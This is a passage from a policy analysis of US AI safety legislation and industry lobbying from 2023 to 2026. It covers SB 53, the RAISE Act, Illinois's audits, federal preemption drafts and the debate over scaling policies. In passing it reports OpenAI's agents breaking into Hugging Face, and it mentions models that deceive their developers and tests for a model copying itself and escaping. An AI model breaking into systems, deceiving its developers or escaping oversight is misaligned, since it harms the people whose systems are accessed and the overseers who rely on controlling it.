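| Let the quality of the policy count towards liability after a catastrophe | Contains no such rule |

SB 53's liability requirements for companies are weaker than those Anthropic had proposed. Liability was the part of Anthropic's plan meant to make weak safety policies expensive.

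Anthropic drew on its experience with its own scaling policy to warn that a detailed law could lock the industry into poor practices. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and applying it to a single product launch still turned up many ambiguities. It called such policies "wet clay". The warning seems well informed, since Anthropic has had to rewrite its thresholds and testing schedule several times since. But the flexibility it asked for also left it free to drop its pledge to pause. A law that enforced parts of these policies would have bound both Anthropic and its competitors.

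Legislators adopted many of the changes, including removing a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division. In a letter to Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and it worried that mandatory auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care". The bill still banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, so Anthropic was at least willing to accept a legal duty not to release such models.

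The letter suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, or between August 2026 and August 2027. California's recent proposal for baseline standards falls within that period.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the legislature passed it. It argued that without a law, developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also wanted the law to require more detail about tests and safeguards and to let regulators update the rules. Its requests did not include outside audits, which legislators had just removed from the bill.

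### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. A year later, OpenAI tried to narrow what SB 53 would mean for it. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

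Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called this a free pass for companies that follow looser rules. That is unfair to the Code, which is stricter than SB 53 on most points. The trouble is that companies could have qualified through either the Code or federal testing. A company that had only agreed to let a federal agency test its models would have satisfied California without publishing a framework. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to federal testing, so it would have qualified immediately. The request favored rules OpenAI already accepted and would have weakened California's rules for every other company that qualified.

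Lehane argued that duplicate rules would slow American companies without binding Chinese ones, and that states lack the security expertise to test models. These are reasonable arguments against fifty different testing regimes but weaker ones against SB 53, which did not require the state to test models. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher quoted in Transformer, doubted that OpenAI cared much about consistent rules across jurisdictions, since it had never set out principles for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

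OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, for all his documents about the bill's potential impact on the company. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government (Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

New York offers the clearest evidence that lobbying changed a bill's text. OpenAI and an industry-funded political group lobbied Governor Hochul to align the RAISE Act with SB 53, according to Winshell's December 2025 article for the San Francisco Public Press. Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced their text with California's. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026), Lehane said that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful at shaping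 both states' laws through their governors. Lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence, and Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions, but Hochul's draft did match what OpenAI had requested.

Lehane also told Politico that regulation was coming in these states anyway, and that the only question was what kind. Under his plan, which he calls "reverse federalism", large states would pass near-identical laws that together work as a national standard while Congress is deadlocked.

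This plan suggested that OpenAI would oppose the audits in Illinois's SB 315, because neither California nor New York required them. Calvin expected that too and was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed the bill. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had meanwhile backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected it from liability for large-scale harm, and that Anthropic lobbied against that bill.

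After Illinois enacted the audits, Lehane listed them among the essential elements of a state law, alongside published frameworks and incident reports (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He warned against "policy creep" beyond those elements. In August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company went beyond its own list by asking California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity.

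In September, the Massachusetts senate was considering a bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). A few days later, OpenAI endorsed four Californian AI bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, the two on auditors, according to Nair (2026). In 2026, OpenAI seems to accept auditors who check whether a company follows its own framework, but not evaluators who judge the danger of its models on a timetable set by law.

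### Google, Meta, investors and their trade groups

Google took no public position on SB 53, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom had signed it. Two trade groups that count some of the large AI companies as members, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, urged Newsom to veto the bill. A company can therefore sound agreeable about a law while a trade group it helps to fund opposes it.

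The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised some provisions for start-ups but objected that the law regulates how companies develop AI, which he thought would entrench the biggest ones.

The same division appeared in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315. TechNet, a trade group, complained that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards, CNHI reported. The Chamber of Progress, which lists Google and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, asked legislators to reject the bill, arguing that it would force companies to expose sensitive systems (WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

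Illinois recorded that its emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had asked for the amendments to its act. The amendments specified who may carry out an audit and what it must include, protected proprietary information, and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. They also stated that the act creates no civil liability. The record doesn't show who asked for which change, so it is unclear whether Anthropic asked for the delay or for the clearer audit rules.

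| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Endorsed | Endorsed | Testified in favour and requested amendments |
| OpenAI | Lobbied against | Lobbied against; asked for other compliance to count | Lobbied to align it with SB 53 | Endorsed |
| Google | Lobbied against | No public position | None documented | Partner of a trade group that opposed it |
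| Meta | Lobbied against | Called it a positive step once signed | None documented | None documented |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Lobbied against | Criticised it once signed | Funded a group that lobbied to weaken it | Partner of a trade group that opposed it |

### What fell out of SB 53, and who asked

SB 53 was strongest in July 2025, when a committee added outside audits and other duties over the industry's objections. Legislators cut it back at the end of August and again in early September.

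| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | Final law | Who asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Technology companies objected; no named request |
| Whistleblowers | Any employee, contractor, director or officer in early drafts | Special protection only for employees in safety roles | AI companies, according to a co-sponsor, who did not name them |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable even if it harmed nobody | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Not documented |
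| Crossing the company's own danger threshold | Reportable the first time a model does so | Not reportable | Not documented |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state | Not documented |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Not documented |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million | Not documented |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned the higher number |

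The lost threshold report would have mattered most for scaling policies. Under the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's amendments, a framework also had to state what the company would do when a model reached each threshold. The state would then have learned whenever a model triggered an if-then commitment and what the company had promised to do. Without this report, California must wait for the company's summaries or a whistleblower to find out.

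The July text of SB 53 already lacked SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, so legislators did not remove it in the same way. The working group Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had barely discussed liability. Legislators did reduce the fines during SB 53's passage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, said AI companies had warned Senator Wiener's team that insiders could reveal proprietary information. He thought the companies had a point about trade secrets, but other early supporters of the bill regretted the result. In 2024 Anthropic had asked for SB 1047's whistleblower rules to exclude contractors, though no document shows that it did the same for SB 53. It had also wanted SB 1047 to exempt military and intelligence operations that serve US national security, and a late amendment to SB 53 exempted harm from lawful federal activity. The overlap may reflect Anthropic's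 influence, but other companies had the same interests.

Wiener's spokesperson said the changes resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave "technical assistance", and Wiener met TechNet. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted which edits, Wiener could not recall many details, and his office said it was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld any direct communications with Wiener, as the law permits.

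Most of the cuts went in the direction the industry wanted, and they were made while the industry was taking part in the discussions. For most of them, nobody can say whether the request came from a particular company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or from the governor's office.

### Money in elections

While legislators were deciding on SB 53, the industry set up super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, which The New Republic described as a $100 million group. Meta launched its own. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* (2025) cites a New York Times figure of up to $200 million for Meta's and Andreessen Horowitz's pledges to two super PACs. The two figures probably overlap, so they should not be added.

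By May 2026, Leading the Future had spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for California's legislature. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

The sums on the side opposed to regulation are much larger. No evidence ties any of this money to a particular clause, and the spending against Bores came after the RAISE Act passed. That spending may work as a warning to other legislators considering sponsoring such a bill.

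### Whether scaling policies changed how companies lobbied

If scaling policies are prototypes for regulation, companies that have them should be more willing to accept laws based on them. OpenAI and Google had such policies in 2024 but still lobbied against SB 1047. Meta, which Anthropic's letter did not list among the companies with such a policy, also opposed the bill. Meta's response to SB 53 was milder, but SB 53 was also a milder bill. There are too few large developers for a proper comparison, and those with policies differ from one another at least as much as they differ from Meta.

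How far a bill went beyond a company's existing practice better predicts the company's position on it. Anthropic and OpenAI came to support laws that make companies publish a framework and follow it, which they were already doing in some form. OpenAI asked for monitoring during training only after it had begun paying for stronger controls itself. We would expect this pattern if responsible scaling policies serve as prototypes for regulation.

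The prediction fails for the most demanding promises. OpenAI and Google had both said they would pause in some circumstances, but OpenAI's 2025 letter did not propose making such a duty binding on everyone. Both companies opposed SB 1047, which shows that making a promise voluntarily didn't lead them to ask for a law requiring it. Their opposition alone doesn't show that they wanted to escape a duty to stop, because they also objected to the bill's liability and costs.

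Anthropic is a partial exception. According to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), it wants each state's law to raise standards for the most powerful AI, while OpenAI wants the states' laws to match. The Massachusetts evaluators would also go beyond Anthropic's own policy, which requires an outside review only in limited circumstances. This is some evidence that Anthropic is acting on more than self-interest. Still, supporting a bill commits a company to little until it passes, and Anthropic might find regular evaluations easier to handle than its rivals would.

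### Who pays for a rule that its supporters already meet

Critics of the industry's endorsements suspect that established companies want regulation because it holds back newcomers. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, made this argument about OpenAI's August request in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said that staff, technology and review committees slow development, and that a company that already has them gains a "moat" against competitors that don't. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that large firms can absorb such costs but young ones often cannot.

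Defenders of the state laws answer that the revenue threshold exempts small firms. Winshell counted only five companies that SB 53's main duties would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

This answers most of the objection. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would also have wanted a low threshold, but legislators raised California's from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic had used the $100 million figure in its proposal for a transparency law, and no document shows who asked for the higher one.

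Jeremy Kudon, who speaks for a coalition of AI start-ups, replied in Illinois that $500 million will soon not be much revenue for an AI company, and that the definition of a frontier developer may cover small firms that build on large open models. His second point is weak, because firms below the revenue threshold are exempt from the audit whatever model they build on. He is partly right about the first, since a hypothetical $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company just over the threshold and 0.02% of the revenue of one earning $10 billion. Medium-sized challengers therefore have the most to lose, though even for them the audit would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

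OpenAI's proposed monitoring could burden companies much more than an audit would, since OpenAI says its new controls have required substantial engineering work and delayed research. Kimura thought such rules might both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary, which seems right. Whether the rule is good depends on how much the untested containment of OpenAI's rivals puts other people at risk, not on why OpenAI asked for it.

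## Federal override of state AI laws

The American laws that draw on scaling policies are all state laws, and Congress could displace them all with a single statute. In a state with no rules on frontier AI, a duty to publish a safety policy is a first step. If Congress adopted the same duty and barred states from going further, that duty would be the most any state could require.

### How federal law displaces state law

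The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so courts won't enforce a state law that conflicts with a valid federal statute. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject or limit what they may require. Lawyers call both of these preemption.

A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since states may set a higher one. Federal law on medical devices is more like a ceiling, because it bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones.

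An executive order generally can't override state law by itself, because it is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The power to displace state law comes from the Constitution, from statutes, and from rules that agencies make under those statutes. A president can order government lawyers to sue a state, but they must then persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. There is no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, so such a suit would probably need a broader argument, for instance that a state law burdens trade between states.

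### One clause with two endings

A hypothetical federal law might read, "A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it." If the law set a floor for state regulation, it would add, "A state may require more." If it set a ceiling, it would add, "No state may impose any other duty concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models."

| State rule | Floor version | Ceiling version |
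|---|---|---|
| California's ten topics for a framework | Stays | Falls |
| New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Stays | Falls |
| Illinois's yearly outside audit | Stays | Falls before it starts in 2028 |
| A future state power to shut down a dangerous model | Allowed | Barred |
| No state rule at all | Developers must publish and follow a framework | The same |

The floor and ceiling versions have the same effect in states without a law, where either would be an improvement, but they differ in states that have already acted. Suppose a developer promises 50 hours of attacks on its biological filters before each release. Under the floor version, an Illinois auditor would still check its logs, and California could one day demand 200 hours. Under the ceiling version, no official could hold the company to more than 50 hours, and the company could rewrite its framework to reduce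 that to ten.

A ceiling would also have stopped Illinois from adding outside audits, the main improvement the states have made to California's template. In terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, a ceiling makes it harder to campaign for a stricter law, because campaigners would have to win in Congress. Without one, they can win in a single large state and hope that companies apply its rules everywhere.

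A ceiling, which bars states from adding to the federal rule, would do little harm if that rule contained strict safety standards and somebody enforced them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). That seems the right test, and the ceiling version of the clause above fails it.

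### Override with nothing in its place

Congress's 2025 attempt would have failed the test because the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill, contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and no federal rules to replace the state ones. Senate rules limit what a budget bill can contain, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision to make compliance a condition of receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025.

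If the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws had survived, companies' own scaling policies might have been the main American rules on catastrophic AI risk until 2035, at least in states that accepted the federal money tied to it. The month it failed, bills were advancing in California, New York and Michigan, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that all three would require major developers to publish safety protocols. Governor Newsom signed California's bill, SB 53, in September.

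The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. In December 2025, an executive order created a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined further limits on funding, according to CSIS.

The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order, Illinois passed its stricter law the following spring, and California's Attorney General has been monitoring companies' compliance with state law. The threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged legislators in other states, but that would be much harder to detect.

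In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national framework that would override existing and future state laws, which the order could not do. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from the same month would have overridden at least some of these laws while preserving some state powers over consumer protection (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

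The administration became more worried about AI in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration had dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Officials considered requiring a government review of models before release, but the president's June order only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access.

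### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a federal law argue that differing state rules are costly for developers and confusing for everyone. The sponsors of a House bill introduced in July said it would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

The federal government is also better placed to test models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and no state has anything comparable. Catastrophes can cross state borders, and people in Ohio have no vote on how strictly California regulates a company whose models could harm them.

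The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is weak for now, since the laws in force in California, New York and Illinois share most of their text. It could become much stronger if California gains the power to shut down a model that hospitals in other states rely on, because Congress would then have a good reason to decide who may give such an order.

The argument for a uniform rule leaves open how strict that rule should be. CSIS thinks Congress should learn from the states' experiments instead of treating them as an impediment. It found four duties in nearly all the state bills and international frameworks it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. These are the obvious candidates for a federal law because companies already accept them. But CSIS also calls them a minimum common denominator, so they would make a poor upper limit on what states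 can require.

### The first federal drafts of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which came close to the ceiling version of the invented clause. Large frontier developers would have had to write and carry out risk management plans before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents to CAISI. CAISI's standards would have been voluntary. The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

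The draft was broader than state law on some points. An incident could count as critical without having caused actual harm, and a catastrophe didn't have to result from a single event, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws do count.

Commentators disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers while sparing laws of general applicability. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws. DLA Piper's reading fits the draft better, because the state laws apply specifically to developers and mostly regulate what they do before release.

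On 16 June more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans) asked Congress to remove the override (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law.

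Obernolte and Trahan responded in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It added independent audits and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI (Policy Gradients). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

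The bill was a better bargain than the June draft because it offered more in return for the override, but it barred new state laws on the subjects where states had been improving on one another's laws. It moved slowly. By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What the companies have asked for

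In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, gives a hostile but detailed account of the bill. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, which is more than California or New York requires. However, the evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would require the court to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to consider the harm of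 leaving the model available. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier suggestions that regulators might set standards and should be able to update the rules.

Anthropic had already said in 2024 that a federal law could displace state rules, so the override was not new. Hashim acknowledges that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

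OpenAI has also pursued uniformity through a plan for near-identical state laws, which would give it much of what a federal override offers. In 2025 it asked California to accept federal testing as compliance with state rules, in effect asking the state to set aside its own requirements. Its position has changed considerably since 2023, when, according to CSIS, it openly advocated licences for powerful models.

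### Three bills that leave stronger state laws alone

By early December 2026 the leading proposals in Congress would no longer override stronger state AI laws. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that sets a federal floor. Senator Adam Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy with a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

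| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Evaluators who can certify themselves | Commerce Department must win a court order | Overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Independent verification organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Stay |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Stay |
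| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release | Stay |

Critics feared that Congress would make publishing a scaling policy the most that the law could require of AI companies. The June draft came close to doing this, but the three later bills do not. The SAFE AI Act would even let CAISI require companies to follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which goes beyond anything in the state laws.

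That bill also shows a practical advantage of a floor. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. State laws would stay in force in the meantime. A ceiling that took effect before the federal standards did would leave a gap in regulation.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the others have none. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. His absence suggests that Republican support depended partly on the override. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Since the White House has asked for an override, one could easily return in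 the final negotiations.

### The White House accord

The administration has meanwhile gone back to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*), has since set deadlines under the accord. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

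In one sense the accord repeats the stage that began in 2023, because it is voluntary, like the promises companies made in Seoul, several of which they never kept. Since it isn't a statute, it can't displace any state law. A company that misses the December deadline would embarrass itself and annoy the White House, but a court could not punish it for breaking the accord.

The accord does, however, ask for audits and a shared minimum standard, which the Seoul commitments left mostly to the companies. California and New York left both out of their laws, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. If the six companies do hire auditors this month, Congress will have practical experience to draw on when it debates the audits in the FRONTIER Act. Voluntary practice would then serve as a prototype for regulation, much as METR hoped in 2023.

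Although the accord is called voluntary, the administration also has leverage over the companies. In June it used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company may therefore keep its promises under the accord because it fears what officials could do under other laws. That makes the promises more reliable for now, but they depend on one administration's attitude, and officials can use such leverage arbitrarily.

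The accord probably prepares the way for binding rules only if someone in Congress takes it up. It could as easily forestall them, since legislators who see auditors at work may think the problem is solved. Congress could also use it to set a weak ceiling, by enacting only what the six companies had accepted and barring states from requiring more. The January standards will be the first real evidence, because they will show whether some of the six companies currently fail to meet the minimum.

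California may be writing its own minimum at the same time. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations Newsom published in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The accord cannot stop California from setting its own minimum, but a federal ceiling could.

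## Whether stronger law would have come without scaling policies

California may soon set its own minimum safety standards for AI, more than three years after Anthropic published the first scaling policy. Critics suspect that a law like this could have come much earlier if officials and advocates had not had voluntary policies to turn to. Their argument has three premises:

1. In 2023 there was real demand for stronger law.
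2. Scaling policies absorbed that demand.
3. The law that followed is weaker as a result.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, if demand for stronger law faded because of an election, scaling policies might not be why the law is weak.

### What people were asking for in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. A week later the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model and to lower the cap over the years.

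In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. He suggested that the standards include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and that independent experts check compliance.

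The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed licensing in a framework published in early September 2023. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have had to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have needed to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and people harmed by AI could have sued. No American state has enacted a comparable system, in which an outside body sets the minimum standard, checks that companies meet it and can refuse permission.

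Prominent people asked for stronger law before scaling policies existed, but it is less clear that they could have got it. No major laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. The six-month pause they had asked for would have ended in the same week that Anthropic published its policy. Governments had already ignored the demand for half a year, so scaling policies can't be the reason it failed, though they may have given officials an easier answer to the alarm behind it. Some of the support for a pause was also weak. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing the call for one.

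Licensing is a better test because it was still under discussion in September 2023. But Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline rather than a bill, and some opponents of licensing had nothing to do with scaling policies. At the hearing where Altman spoke, IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. A year later OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, which did not even require a licence.

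The closest the United States came to limiting computing power was a reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold later used in SB 53. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

AI companies had also made other voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Without scaling policies, officials inclined to take companies at their word could still have relied on these vaguer promises.

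### Whether advocates backed the wrong plan

Scaling policies could have reduced demand for a law by reassuring officials, as Malhotra's experiments on environmental programmes would suggest. They could also have occupied the people who would otherwise have campaigned for one. The forestalling model leaves out this second effect because it assumes that the public will campaign whenever a law would add enough to justify the campaign, whether or not anyone is available to run it.

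Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this argument in the comments under Karnofsky's February 2026 post. In 2023 he was among those who wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and that they should slow it down directly, for instance by limiting the computing power companies could use for training. Others thought policymakers would more easily accept conditional commitments, which require nothing until a model becomes dangerous.

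Habryka wrote that most of the talent and money went into conditional, or "if-then", commitments. People built up testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to supply the "if", and took jobs in companies and governments to negotiate the "then". He thinks no other decision did more to determine where people in AI safety worked. In his view the plan failed because no company or country really adopted such commitments, the few that came close regretted it, and there were no clear tests of dangerous capabilities.

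Karnofsky agreed that some of the founding hopes for scaling policies now look untenable. Political will to slow AI for safety's sake had fallen well short of what he had hoped for, but he thought this counted even more against movements for an immediate pause. He had seen support for requiring developers to report large training runs, but roughly none for limiting those runs. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause, because researchers would have lost opportunities to learn about alignment while the risk of catastrophe barely fell.

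Habryka replied that he had never thought a sudden pause was feasible in 2023. He used "direct regulation" to mean measures such as liability for harm, taxes on AI chips, extensive audits and moratoriums on building data centres, which slow development a little now and make it easier to slow it further later. He cited the liability provisions in SB 1047 and Senator Bernie Sanders's advocacy of a data centre moratorium as signs of support. He was wary of licensing and guessed it would backfire. So one of the most forceful critics of scaling policies does not regard licensing, the leading legislative proposal of 2023, as the opportunity that those policies displaced.

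Karnofsky thought the comparison was unfair, because "direct regulation" covers far more than one kind of company policy. He suggested comparing campaigns for scaling policies, and for laws built on them, with campaigns for deliberately slowing AI down. SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice include significant elements of scaling policies, he wrote, while the campaigns for a slowdown had made no progress.

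Habryka and Karnofsky both cite European rules to support their positions. Habryka points to the AI Act, whose duties apply to every frontier developer without waiting for a test result, and Karnofsky points to the Code, whose method resembles a scaling policy. Both describe their texts accurately. The Act was proposed before scaling policies existed and the Code came after them, which suggests that regulators can combine direct duties with capability tests rather than having to choose between them.

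### How many campaigners were there to lose?

Habryka's impression was that around 60% of talent and funding in AI safety moved to plans of this kind, but other participants disputed that figure. He also suggested that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 revolved around its scaling policy. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound remotely right, and Habryka cut his estimate for the company to 15–20%.

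Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another commenter listed fourteen people at METR, including Barnes, who had been involved in the field for years. Barnes agreed that she had overstated her claim but maintained that METR had not drawn much talent away from technical work.

The effect on legislation depends more on what the people who worked on scaling policies would otherwise have done than on how many there were. Someone who designs biology tests might have gone into technical research rather than lobbying. Habryka's argument is stronger for people who organise and persuade, whose work he values more at the margin. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only fifteen full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. The estimate is from 2026 and does not explain why there are so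 few, but with numbers this small, even ten more people in 2023 might have made a difference.

Some people in the discussion had changed their minds. One wrote that Habryka's view of scaling policies had "aged better" than their own, though they disagreed with significant parts of his comment. Another, who liked Anthropic's new policy, thought that focusing on unilateral if-then commitments had turned out to be a mistake. Hubinger had also given up some of his early hopes about regulation, and Karnofsky some of his about how clear the tests would be.

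These are good reasons to think that scaling policies achieved less than their advocates hoped, but much weaker reasons to think that the policies displaced something better, since the alternatives might have failed too. Barnes also said that METR's work can be useful without if-then commitments, because an independent organisation that understands the risks can help governments respond sensibly if political will rises later.

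### What California did with and without a strong law

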